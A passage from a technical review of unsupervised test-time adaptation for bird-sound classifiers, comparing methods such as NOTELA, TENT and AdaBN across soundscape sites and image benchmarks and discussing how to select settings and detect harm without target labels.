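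Neighbours add only 1.1 points of mAP in this experiment, but they seem to matter more at the test sites, where NOTELA averages 61.6 mAP and the dropout student averages 55.4. At Powdermill the difference is 12.8 points. Boudiaf and colleagues chose the settings on the High Sierras data, so an experiment there is unlikely to show how much the neighbours help at sites the settings suit less well. They report that NOTELA remained stable at the sites where the dropout student declined.

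NOTELA beat the source model at all six sites on both metrics, by an average of 10.4 points in mAP and 4.4 points in cmAP. It had the best score of any method in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was cmAP in Hawai'i, where the dropout student scored 36.4 and NOTELA 36.2.

These results still need independent confirmation, and no outside group appears to have published a replication on the bird recordings. The team that designed NOTELA also implemented and tuned the methods it was compared with. The recordings from Caples, Colombia and the High Sierras were unreleased when the paper appeared, so others could not have repeated the choice of settings on the same data at the time. A replication with a different bird classifier would be especially informative, because every score in the table comes from adapting the same source model.

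## Choosing settings and detecting harm without labels

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of steps, and the confidence a prediction needs before the model trains on it. Depending on these settings, the same method can improve on the source model or ruin it. Developers normally try many settings and keep the ones that score best on labelled examples. Source-free adaptation assumes no labelled target examples are available, so its users need another way to choose.

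### Borrowing labels from another site

Boudiaf and colleagues used labels from the High Sierras to choose settings. For every method, they tried three learning rates and four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to train all the parameters or only those of the normalization layers, which gives 48 combinations. Pseudo-labelling also has four possible thresholds, which makes 192, in line with their figure of about 200 runs per method. They then used the best-performing settings at all six test sites.

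The table shows how each method changed mAP, in percentage points:

| Method | High Sierras | Average of test sites | Worst test site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTELA | +14.3 | +10.4 | +4.0 (Colombia) |
| Dropout student | +13.0 | +4.2 | −2.1 (Colombia) |
| DUST | +12.2 | +4.4 | +0.3 (Powdermill) |
| Pseudo-labelling | +8.2 | −3.1 | −23.8 (Hawai'i) |
| SHOT | +3.7 | +0.8 | −9.1 (Sapsucker Woods) |
| NRC | +2.3 | +0.3 | −14.0 (Hawai'i) |
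| TENT | −10.3 | −11.4 | −32.8 (Sapsucker Woods) |
| AdaBN | −10.8 | −9.3 | −21.1 (Hawai'i) |

TENT and AdaBN failed in the High Sierras and everywhere else, so the High Sierras results were a useful warning against both. But all six self-training methods gained less on average at the test sites than in the High Sierras. Some shrinkage is normal, because the best of 200 runs owes part of its score to chance. The serious failure is pseudo-labelling, which gained 8.2 points in the High Sierras but lost 23.8 in Hawai'i.

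Settings borrowed from another dataset can fail on images too. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) tuned EATA on CIFAR100-C, a set of corrupted photographs, and used the same settings on another set, ImageNet-C. EATA's accuracy there was 14.60%, lower than the source model's 17.97% and the 35.98% EATA reached with the best settings.

### When to stop

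The number of steps is especially hard to carry over from one site to another. In the bird experiment, the dropout student improved mAP at every site only if training stopped early enough, and the right stopping point differed between sites.

Cygert and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran TENT through the CIFAR100-C test images ten times. With settings chosen on another benchmark, TENT's accuracy was 59.56% after one pass but 28.68% over ten. The best settings gave 60.36% over ten passes, so adapting for longer was not harmful in itself. A continuous recorder produces 17,280 five-second clips a day, so settings that are safe in a short test could fail within weeks of use.

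### Signals that need no target labels

Cygert and colleagues also tested ways of choosing settings without target labels. They ran seven adaptation methods on five image datasets, with at least eight combinations of settings for most methods, and let each signal pick a combination:

- Entropy picks the most confident predictions.
- Consistency picks the model whose predictions change least when the image is blurred, cropped or recoloured.
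- Neighbourhood density picks the model that places each image close to many others with similar predictions.
- Source accuracy picks the model that still does best on labelled source images.

These are the accuracies for TENT and for AdaContrast, a method that trains a model to give consistent answers to altered versions of an image:

| Settings chosen by | TENT, CIFAR100-C | TENT, ImageNet-C | AdaContrast, CIFAR100-C | AdaContrast, ImageNet-C |
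|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.55% | 17.97% | 53.55% | 17.97% |
| Entropy | 5.32% | 1.52% | 63.69% | 33.29% |
| Consistency | 59.56% | 29.79% | 37.97% | 3.90% |
| Neighbourhood density | 40.78% | 27.97% | 64.43% | 31.79% |
| Source accuracy | 59.93% | 27.98% | 64.43% | 33.29% |
| 100 random target labels | 59.17% | 30.29% | 64.43% | 31.81% |
| All target labels | 60.16% | 31.37% | 64.43% | 33.29% |

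Entropy was very unreliable for evaluating TENT, which minimizes entropy, and so was consistency for evaluating AdaContrast, which trains for consistency. A method can score very well on its own objective while its accuracy collapses, so a signal is more useful when the method hasn't trained on it.

Choosing settings by source accuracy never led to a collapsed model in these four cases. But this method requires labelled source data, and it relies on the settings that preserve source accuracy also suiting the target. A bird classifier could keep its score on clear focal recordings and still get worse at faint songs.

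Sometimes it is better not to adapt the model. On DomainNet-126, a dataset of images in different styles such as drawings and photographs, TENT reached 52.24% even with the best settings, while the source model scored 54.71%. Comparing only adapted models with one another would not reveal this.

### How entropy can approve a failure

Suppose four species, one of them a wren, are equally common at a site and every clip contains exactly one of them. The source model gives its first choice a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and it is right in 80% of clips. After adaptation, the model gives the wren 0.97 in every clip and the others 0.01 each.

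| | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.94 | 80% |
| Adapted model | 0.17 | 25% |

Choosing by entropy would select the adapted model. Checking the mix of predictions can't establish whether that model is wrong. Predicting wrens everywhere is a reason for suspicion, but at a site where 97% of clips contain a wren, the same predictions would be 97% correct, with the same entropy and the same mix.

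An estimate of the true class mix would solve this problem, but making one runs into the same difficulty. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) proposes an estimator that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. Like older estimators, it assumes that each class looks the same in source and target. If noise hides every species except a loud wren, the estimator may count the missing detections as a change in the class mix.

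### Agreement and consistency

Comparing the adapted model's predictions with the source model's puts a limit on how much adaptation can have changed accuracy. If both models predict the same top species in 96% of clips, they are right or wrong together on those clips, so top-1 accuracy can't have changed by more than four points. This bound holds under any kind of shift. If they differ in 30% of clips, accuracy could have risen or fallen by as much as 30 points, and agreement doesn't show which.

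Agreement among several models is weaker evidence. It supports a prediction only when the models tend to make different mistakes, and wind noise that masks a wren's call can cause all of them to make the same one.

Testing whether a model's predictions stay consistent when a clip is altered assumes that the alteration doesn't change the right answer. A little added noise won't change the answer for a loud song, but it may erase a faint one. Unlike with photographs, choosing a harmless alteration for sounds requires some knowledge of the species, since shifting the pitch could turn one bird's call into another's. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by reporting no bird in any clip.

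Looking for tight groups of similar predictions has a related weakness. In the earlier example of repeated voting, 70% of the wren clips were clear and 30% faint, and each kind resembled only itself. The table adds how often two clips of the same kind receive the same label:

| Round | Agreement between similar clips | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 83% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 87% | 21.6% |
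| 3 | 91% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 95% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 98% | 29.1% |

Agreement rises in every round, but error is lowest after the first, so choosing the round with the highest agreement would select the model with the highest error in the table.

### Distance and estimated accuracy

Another approach is to measure the distance between the source and target data and expect a larger loss when that distance is greater. In *Towards Domain Shift in Location-Mismatch Scenarios for Bird Activity Detection*, Latifi Bidarouni and Abeßer (2024) tested this on recordings from many locations, using classifiers for the simpler task of detecting whether any bird was calling. They found that the distribution of sound energy across frequency bands can provide useful measures of the shift.

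Such a measure may help identify difficult sites, but a large distance can occur with little or no harm to recognition. River noise below the frequency range of every local bird changes the energy distribution a lot but may hardly affect recognition. A change in the mix of species also moves the average features, even if the classifier recognises each species as well as before.

Distance is even less suitable for judging adaptation, because some methods reduce it by design. AdaBN gives each normalized channel the same mean and variance on the target as it had on the source. A distance based on those two numbers would therefore be close to zero even in Hawai'i, where AdaBN did the most damage.

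Confidence can also be used to estimate accuracy, because a well-calibrated model's average top probability equals its accuracy. Noise can make this estimate too low. In the playback experiment, BirdNET's confidence fell much further with distance than its accuracy did. Entropy minimization can make the estimate too high. In the wren example, a model with an accuracy of 25% had an average confidence of 97%.

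### Where adaptation helped and harmed on images

Users could avoid harm without measuring accuracy if it occurred only under recognisable conditions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* looked for such conditions in CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to small photographs at five levels of severity. For each of the 75 combinations, it compared the source model with three adaptation methods on 10,000 images.

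| Method | Average gain | Conditions with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 13.29 points | 6 of 75 |
| Recomputed normalization statistics | 12.17 points | 7 of 75 |
| EATA | 12.25 points | 7 of 75 |

Most of the losses occurred with mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. These losses were small. TENT lost 1.14 points on the mildest change in brightness, while on the hardest condition it raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%. EATA's filter excluded so many images that its extra training had almost no effect, and its results differed from those of recomputed statistics by only 0.09 points on average.

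TENT and AdaBN lowered mAP at every soundscape site, even though the source model had plenty of room for improvement at all of them. These bird results do not support the image study's suggestion to adapt the source model when it performs poorly and leave it alone when it performs well. The image study used one source model and one benchmark, so its conditions for harm may not hold elsewhere.

### Monitoring an adapted model

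*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that checks for signs of failure while the model is in use. It raises an alarm when the adapted model's average error appears to exceed the source model's original error by more than a tolerance, usually five percentage points.

The monitor flags a prediction as doubtful if its highest probability is below a threshold, which it sets with 1,000 labelled source examples. Leaving out the corrections for sampling error, it estimates that

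target error ≥ share of doubtful target predictions − share of source predictions that are doubtful but correct

If 40% of target predictions are doubtful, and 5% of source predictions were doubtful but correct, the error should be at least 35%.

This assumes that the number of doubtful but correct predictions rises from source to target by no more than the number of confident errors on the target. Distant birds could easily break this assumption. Suppose the doubtful 40% of predictions consists of 30% correct predictions and 10% errors, and another 5% of predictions are confident errors. The true error is then 15%, less than half of the supposed minimum. Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption usually held in their image experiments, but checking it requires labelled target data.

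On photographs with severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested, and it raised none on unshifted photographs. It also detected the collapse when TENT was deliberately made to fail with a very high learning rate, even though the monitor relies on the model's own probabilities. It could probably detect this because it reruns each adapted model on the labelled source examples and adjusts the threshold.

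The alarm compares the adapted model's performance on target data with the source model's performance on source data. Bird classifiers are usually much less accurate on soundscapes than on focal recordings, so the alarm could sound even if adaptation had helped. A user therefore couldn't rely on it to decide whether to return to the source model.

### Resetting

Periodically returning to the source model limits how much error builds up. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares fixed schedules with a rule that resets a model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. The rule compares each batch with a moving average of earlier batches. It starts with the layers nearest the output and resets more layers when the concentration is further above normal.

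They tested this on long streams of photographs in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. On the hardest streams, the source model had an accuracy of 1.27%. The table shows two adaptation methods:

| Method | No added resets | Fixed schedule | Adaptive resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.32% | 9.77% | 17.10% |
| ROID | 12.48% | 15.41% | 22.21% |

Without resets, ETA ended up worse than the source model. Both kinds of reset prevented this, and the adaptive rule also preserved more of what the model had learned.

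Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, nobody can tell whether predictions are concentrated in a few classes because the model has collapsed or because the data really contain few. They argue that mistaken resets do little harm, and in one of their tests, allowing more of them improved accuracy. A dawn chorus dominated by one species might trigger a reset every morning, which would discard some adaptation but leave a usable model.

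Resets help only when harm accumulates across batches. If recomputing normalization statistics removes the signal of a common honeycreeper, the signal will be removed again in the next batch after a reset. The reset rule also has its own settings, which Lim and colleagues chose on a small part of one of the hardest streams.

### Asking for labels during use

A user can also ask an expert for occasional labels. *WISE-ATTA* proposes a method that requests at most one label for every two batches of 64 images. When a batch has more confident predictions than usual, the method requests a label for the image whose prediction has moved furthest from the recent average. This is meant to correct a model that is mostly reliable but still changing.

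On ImageNet-K, one of its test sets, this gave an error of 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for a method that used one label per batch and 58.1% for one that used three. The improvement is small, but this approach used at most half as many labels as either. At the same rate, a recorder that runs all day would require up to 135 labels daily.

These labels would measure accuracy poorly because the method chooses images by their predictions, and an accuracy estimate needs a random sample. With sigmoid outputs, the most confident batches may be those with the fewest birds, so a version for birds would need a different rule for when to ask for labels.

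### Why some target labels are necessary

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what unlabelled data can provide. It studies classifiers that return a set of plausible classes, where the set must include the right class at least, say, 90% of the time for every class.

Two forests could produce exactly the same faint sounds, which come from distant wrens in one and squeaking branches in the other. A classifier that must detect 90% of the wrens needs a low threshold in the first forest, but in the second, that threshold adds the label "wren" to many prediction sets for no benefit. The source labels and unlabelled recordings are identical in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can choose the right threshold for both forests.

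The proof allows any change in the relation between inputs and labels. Assuming a more restricted change, such as pure label shift, can make label-free guarantees possible, but soundscapes do not come with evidence that such an assumption holds.

### A test on local recordings

The most direct test is to run the source model and the adapted model on the same labelled clips from the site:

1. Draw clips at random from recordings that played no part in adaptation.
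2. Find the top species from each model.
3. Ask an expert to check only the clips where the two models differ, without knowing which model named which species.
4. Count the clips that only the source model got right and those that only the adapted model got right.

The change in accuracy is the difference between these two counts divided by the total number of clips drawn. The expert can skip clips where the models agree because they don't affect this difference.

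Let δ be the drop to detect and D the share of clips on which exactly one model is right. The standard approximation for the number of clips is

n = (z_α + z_β)² · (D − δ²) / δ²

For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. This gives:

| Drop in accuracy | D | Clips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 242 |
| 5 points | 20% | 489 |
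| 5 points | 30% | 736 |
| 24 points | 40% | 37 |

Testing each model on a separate sample would take far more clips, about 1,230 per sample to detect a drop from 50% to 45%.

D is unknown in advance, but it can't exceed the share of clips where the models name different species, which can be measured without labels. If the models differ on 30% of clips, 736 clips are enough, and the expert has to check only the roughly 221 where they differ.

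Neighbouring clips often share the same bird and the same weather, so they provide less information than clips from different recordings. With ten clips per recording and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the number of clips needed rises from 736 to about 1,400. Taking one clip from each of many recordings avoids most of this increase. Empty clips count as errors for both models, so at a site where 68% of clips are empty, a five-point drop overall is a drop of about 16 points on clips with birds.

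With a hundred labelled images, Cygert and colleagues usually chose settings within one percentage point of the best, probably because bad settings often failed badly. With D at 20%, a hundred clips would be enough to catch most severe failures, but would reveal a moderate drop of five points only about 30% of the time.

The clips used to choose the settings should not be reused for the final test. With 489 clips and D at 20%, chance alone moves a measured difference by about two points. If 200 settings were all exactly as good as the source model, and their results varied independently, the best would still appear to gain about 5.5 points.

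The source model should remain in use unless the adapted one is clearly better, since a drop can be real even when it is not statistically significant. The formula gives the same number of clips for detecting a five-point gain.

This test covers average top-1 accuracy, which depends mostly on common species. The same approach works for mAP if D − δ² is replaced with the variance of the difference in each clip's score. It doesn't work for cmAP, because cmAP ranks all clips together for each species.

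Checking every species separately requires much more labelling. Under Han and colleagues' procedure, checking 27 species against a 90% target with 90% overall confidence requires at least 60 labelled clips per species. For a bird that calls in one clip out of 1,000, finding 60 by random sampling would take about 60,000 clips, or 83 hours of audio.

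## How these shifts differ from the standard vision benchmarks

AdaBN and TENT lowered mAP at all six bird test sites. But when Boudiaf and colleagues ran the same methods on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, AdaBN raised accuracy from 56.66% to 80.10% and TENT raised it to 82.69%. Bird soundscapes differ from corrupted photographs in many ways, so we can't tell from this contrast which difference matters.

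### What the image benchmarks hold fixed

CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 small photographs of each of ten kinds of animal or vehicle. Each corruption has five levels of severity. ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions to test photographs from ImageNet, with 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Every photograph keeps its label, so the class proportions stay the same, and researchers can compare a classifier's answers for the same photograph with and without the corruption.

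The other three benchmarks use new images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, found by searching for terms such as "art", "cartoon" and "graffiti". ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 images from Google Images searches for sketches of all 1,000 classes. In VisDA-C, a classifier trains on synthetic images of 12 kinds of object and must recognise them in photographs.

| Benchmark | What changes in the inputs | Classes present in the target | Labels per input | Class proportions in the target |
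|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | One corruption at a time | 10 of 10 | 1 | Equal |
| ImageNet-C | One corruption at a time | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1 | Equal |
| ImageNet-R | Photographs become art, cartoons and other renditions | 200 of 1,000 | 1 | Uneven |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Photographs become sketches | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1 | Nearly equal |
| VisDA-C | Synthetic images become photographs | 12 of 12 | 1 | Somewhat uneven |
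| Bird soundscapes | Noise, distance, echoes, overlap, and the mix of songs and calls | 19 to 96 of 10,932 | 1.2 to 3.2 on average | Set by the local birds |

All of these benchmarks, including the bird one, contain only classes that the classifier knows. ImageNet-R is a partial exception to the rule that every class occurs, because it lacks 800 of the classes that a classifier trained on all of ImageNet can predict. It still contains a fifth of ImageNet's classes, while each site in the bird benchmark contains under 1% of the bird classifier's species.

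A photograph in ImageNet may show several objects, but it has only one official label. An adaptation method can therefore assume that every input has exactly one correct label. This assumption fails for a recording of a dawn chorus, where several bird species sing at once and each needs its own label.

Applying one corruption at a time also makes the shift easier to correct. In the earlier single-channel example, the average activation was 2 for species A and 0 for species B. Suppose the two are equally common, and wind adds 3 to the activation of every clip. The classifier then gets 49% of clips wrong with the old normalization statistics and 16% with recomputed ones. If wind affects only half of the clips, recomputing the statistics raises the error from 32% to 35%, because the new average is too high for the quiet clips and too low for the windy ones. A season of soundscapes resembles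 this mixed case, since it contains calm mornings, gales and rain. Boudiaf and colleagues did not measure how much this mixture contributed to AdaBN's failure.

### The same methods on images

For the image experiments, Boudiaf and colleagues chose each method's settings on three of the hardest corruptions in ImageNet-C (contrast, glass blur and snow). They then tested the methods on the other four benchmarks, using the highest severity for CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with scores below the source model's in bold. The last column instead gives average mAP over the six bird sites, so it is useful only for comparing methods.

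| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | VisDA-C | Birds (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.66 | 23.16 | 21.67 | 51.80 | 51.2 |
| AdaBN | 80.10 | 24.54 | 22.55 | 65.63 | **41.9** |
| TENT | 82.69 | 28.78 | 27.56 | 71.03 | **39.8** |
| Pseudo-labelling | 83.85 | 26.54 | **2.03** | **50.16** | **48.1** |
| SHOT | 82.63 | 24.49 | 26.16 | 76.06 | 52.0 |
| NRC | 80.58 | 25.73 | 23.66 | 69.13 | 51.5 |
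| DUST | 80.07 | 24.61 | 22.54 | 65.29 | 55.6 |
| Dropout student | 82.18 | 29.14 | 27.49 | 69.90 | 55.4 |
| NOTELA | 82.21 | 32.97 | 30.92 | 72.08 | 61.6 |

Adaptation improved on the source model in 30 of the 32 image comparisons, but it lowered mAP in 18 of the 48 bird comparisons. All eight methods raised accuracy on all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, which was especially easy to adapt to.

The gain from AdaBN depends heavily on the kind of shift. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy from 28.16% to 73.31% for photographs with Gaussian noise, but only from 91.28% to 92.20% for changes in brightness. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it raised accuracy by about one point. AdaBN rescales each channel, which can't remove the differences in line, shading and texture between a sketch of a dog and a photograph of one.

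DUST's scores are within half a point of AdaBN's on all four image benchmarks. This suggests that DUST's gains on images came mostly from recomputing the normalization statistics, and very little from training on its own labels. On birds, DUST raised average mAP, while AdaBN lowered it. So a method can score well on images because of a component that doesn't help on birds.

The worst failure on images was pseudo-labelling on ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy fell from 21.67% to 2.03%, averaged over five random seeds with a margin of 1.5 points. But pseudo-labelling had the best score of any method on CIFAR-10-C.

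Pseudo-labelling also collapses on ImageNet-Sketch, which has one label per image, classes of nearly equal size and no sound. It can therefore fail without the multiple labels, class imbalance or sound found in the bird data. The source model's low accuracy on sketches probably contributed, because most of the initial labels were wrong. But the source model was almost as inaccurate on ImageNet-R, where pseudo-labelling raised accuracy by about three points, though results varied widely between runs. Having fewer classes may have helped on ImageNet-R, and the settings, which were chosen on corrupted photographs, may also have suited it better.

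### Removing the clips with several birds

Boudiaf and colleagues tested the effect of multiple labels by discarding every segment with more than one labelled species. This allowed them to replace the separate sigmoids with a softmax and measure ordinary accuracy. They again chose the settings on one site and tested on the other six. Accuracies below the source model's are in bold:

| Site | Source model | AdaBN | TENT | Pseudo-labelling | SHOT | NRC | DUST | Dropout student | NOTELA |
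|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada | 29.9 | **14.2** | **7.3** | 60.2 | **23.9** | 42.8 | 49.8 | 62.5 | 73.5 |
| Powdermill | 51.4 | **30.9** | 74.3 | 93.1 | **15.2** | 55.2 | 62.9 | **44.6** | 90.5 |
| Hawai'i | 24.0 | **13.0** | 29.9 | 50.0 | **6.8** | 26.9 | 44.2 | 56.1 | 29.1 |
| Caples | 15.4 | **10.1** | **8.0** | 33.7 | 17.6 | 27.5 | 34.8 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 33.5 | **25.5** | **5.4** | 58.7 | **21.9** | **16.7** | 43.2 | 49.4 | 63.3 |
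| Colombia | 19.6 | **14.2** | **5.0** | 24.0 | **18.9** | 29.4 | 32.7 | 27.7 | 32.5 |

Pseudo-labelling improved the most. With several labels per clip, it had lowered mAP in Hawai'i and at Sapsucker Woods, but with one label per clip it beat the source model at all six sites. The change from mAP to accuracy doesn't explain this. On a clip with one bird, average precision is one divided by the rank of the right species, so mAP can't be lower than accuracy when both are computed over the same list of species. Pseudo-labelling's accuracy of 50.0% in Hawai'i therefore implies an mAP of at least 50.0, compared with 28.0 there on all clips.

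AdaBN still failed at every site. This fits the explanation that it removes part of the signal of common species, which it would do regardless of how many birds are in a clip or how the network turns scores into probabilities.

TENT's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 5.4% at Sapsucker Woods but rose from 51.4% to 74.3% at Powdermill, and it also rose in Hawai'i. Powdermill and Hawai'i have the fewest species of the test sites, and a model that predicts the same species for every clip can score higher where one species is very common. If half of the single-bird clips at a site contain the same species, always predicting that species gives 50% accuracy. The rise at Powdermill could therefore be a real improvement or a partial collapse onto a common bird. Class-wise scores would distinguish the two, but Boudiaf and colleagues report only accuracy for this experiment.

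On all clips, SHOT lowered mAP only at Sapsucker Woods, but on single-bird clips it lowered accuracy at five of the six sites. This might be because it penalizes predicting some species more often than others, which with a softmax moves probability to species that don't live at the site. However, NRC has a similar penalty and improved on the source model at five sites.

Overall, adaptation lowered the score in 17 of 48 comparisons, almost the same as the 18 of 48 on all clips. Having several labels per clip therefore can't be the main cause of every failure, although it probably explains much of what happened to pseudo-labelling.

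The experiment also changed more than the number of labels. Discarding clips with several birds removes most of the overlapping sound and changes the proportions of the species, since a bird that usually sings alongside others becomes rarer. Powdermill, with an average of 3.2 labels per segment, probably lost most of its clips. Boudiaf and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not exactly comparable. A cleaner test would run each method twice on the single-bird clips, once with sigmoids and once with a softmax.

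The paper's text also slightly overstates NOTELA's results. In the table, NOTELA had the best result at three of the six sites (the Sierra Nevada, Caples and Sapsucker Woods), not four as the text says. In Colombia, DUST scored 32.7% and NOTELA 32.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. In Hawai'i, NOTELA's 29.1% was far behind the dropout student's 56.1%. NOTELA did beat the source model at every site, as the paper reports.

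### Is the bird shift simply more severe?

If severity means low accuracy before adaptation, it doesn't separate the birds from the images. The source model's accuracy on single-bird clips averaged 29.0% over the six sites, higher than on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Some cases with similar starting points had opposite results:

| Data | Before adaptation | After TENT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 28.16% | 76.58% |
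| ImageNet-Sketch | 21.67% | 27.56% |
| Sierra Nevada, single-bird clips | 29.9% | 7.3% |
| Sapsucker Woods, single-bird clips | 33.5% | 5.4% |

Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't make TENT fail. But accuracy is a crude measure of a shift's severity. Random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10-C and almost 0% with 10,932 species, so 30% accuracy is much further above chance for a bird classifier. Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in their confidence, or in how well their features still separate the classes.

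### Adding label shift to images

Researchers can test class imbalance on images by changing how many examples of each class they draw. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) did this with 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including CIFAR-10-C and VisDA-C. It describes the original label shift in these datasets as minor or absent. To add more, the researchers drew random class proportions for each target and sampled examples to match, with five levels from no added shift to severe. They trained over 30,000 models for the resulting 560 pairs of source and target data.

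Adaptation often improved on a classifier trained only on source data when there was little or no label shift, but under severe label shift, every method except Noisy Student tended to do worse than that classifier on images. The input shifts were the same at every level of label shift, so the added label shift caused the decline. Severe label shift can therefore make adaptation harmful even in single-label image classification.

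Garg and colleagues also tested a remedy with two parts. During adaptation, they resampled the target images so that the model's predicted classes were equally common. Afterwards, they estimated the true proportions and corrected the model's probabilities with the formula for label shift. These are average accuracies over all five levels of label shift:

| Dataset | Source only | Recomputed statistics | With both corrections | TENT | With both corrections |
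|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and variants | 89.1% | 89.2% | 92.9% | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| VisDA-C | 53.4% | 60.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Hospital slides | 77.0% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| Satellite images | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| All 11 image datasets | 68.9% | 69.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 71.1% |

On CIFAR-10 and its variants, neither method helped on average until Garg and colleagues corrected for the class mix. This supports the explanation that an unfamiliar class mix distorts the normalization statistics. The results before correction are not comparable with AdaBN's 23-point gain on CIFAR-10-C, because Garg and colleagues used fewer corruptions, some of them milder, and trained their source models with strong augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

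Both methods reduced accuracy on satellite images, and the corrections hardly changed this, so imbalance wasn't the only problem. On VisDA-C, the corrections slightly reduced the gain, probably because they depend on the model's predictions, which were often wrong.

Label shift did little harm in the earlier experiment on clean ImageNet photographs, but that network didn't use batch statistics. Label shift may also do much more harm when the inputs change at the same time, as they do in soundscapes, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

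None of the image datasets is nearly as imbalanced as the bird classifier's case, where more than 10,800 classes never occur. Resampling by predicted class would also be hard to use on a soundscape, because the classifier would predict some species that don't live there, and balancing would give those errors more weight.

### Camera traps, satellites and hospital slides

Methods for coping with shifts also fall short on images from the field, which suggests that sound itself isn't the problem. Researchers had begun collecting harder image benchmarks before the bird study. *WILDS* (2020) is a set of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and later years. On all ten, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the shifted data than on data like the training set, and existing methods for coping with shifts didn't close the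 gap.

The camera-trap dataset is the closest of these to the bird recordings. Automatic cameras photograph passing animals, and the classifier has to identify the species at locations that were not in its training data. Lighting, background, vegetation and species frequencies all change with the location. Each photograph has one of 182 labels.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and tested whether they helped. The scores below are from locations, years or hospitals outside the training data. They are macro F1 (averaged over species) for camera traps, accuracy in the worst region for satellite images, and plain accuracy for hospital slides.

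| Method | Camera traps | Satellite images | Hospital slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data only | 32.2 | 34.8 | 82.0 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 31.9 | 34.6 | 68.4 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 30.3 | 33.7 | 67.7 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| SwAV pre-training | 29.0 | 36.3 | 91.4 |

FixMatch is a form of pseudo-labelling that trains the model to predict the same label for an altered image as for the original. SwAV learns features from unlabelled images before the model is trained on any labels.

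Pseudo-labelling scored below the baseline on all three datasets, and no method improved on the baseline for camera traps. Noisy Student and SwAV clearly helped with satellite images and hospital slides. The baseline on hospital slides had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs, so the exact sizes of the differences there are uncertain.

A mistake in the code probably didn't cause the failures. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on a standard benchmark where the shift is from photographs to sketches, and all but one of the methods they tested beat the baseline. The methods failed on camera traps, even though both tasks consist of images with one label each.

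These methods also trained on labelled source data alongside the unlabelled data, and Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings using labelled examples from other locations. Someone with a downloaded bird classifier would have neither advantage. But the unlabelled camera-trap photographs came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them at the test locations, whereas the bird methods adapted to recordings from the test site itself. This difference can't explain why pseudo-labelling failed on satellite images and hospital slides, where the unlabelled images did come from the target.

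Sagawa and colleagues showed that the unlabelled photographs contained plenty of useful information by training on their true labels, which raised the camera-trap score to 44.0 and the satellite score to 58.7. Pseudo-labelling also did badly outside image classification, lowering average precision on a dataset of molecules from 28.3 to 19.7.

Sound may still matter indirectly, through data augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues note that the successful methods relied heavily on augmentation, which is much better developed for photographs than for other kinds of data. Changing the colours of a tissue slide imitates another hospital's stain, and this alone raised the baseline's accuracy on the hospital slides from 70.8% to 82.0%. A bird-sound classifier would need augmentations that imitate distance and echoes without hiding the call.

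Researchers have continued to use these datasets. Garg and colleagues took their satellite images and hospital slides from WILDS. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses the same two datasets and the camera-trap images to study whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

In the speech experiment by Shao and colleagues, recomputed statistics and TENT both worked well on spoken digits in household noise. These methods can therefore work on sound and fail on images. Modality alone doesn't determine whether they work, although it may make some shifts harder to correct.

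### Facial expressions

In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) tested eight adaptation methods on photographs of faces. They trained classifiers to recognise seven expressions in one of three collections and tested them on another. The collections differ in how their makers found the photographs, who appears in them and how carefully people labelled them.

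The table includes T3A, a method that leaves the network unchanged and compares each input with an average of confident examples from each class.

| Training data → test data | No adaptation | TENT | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
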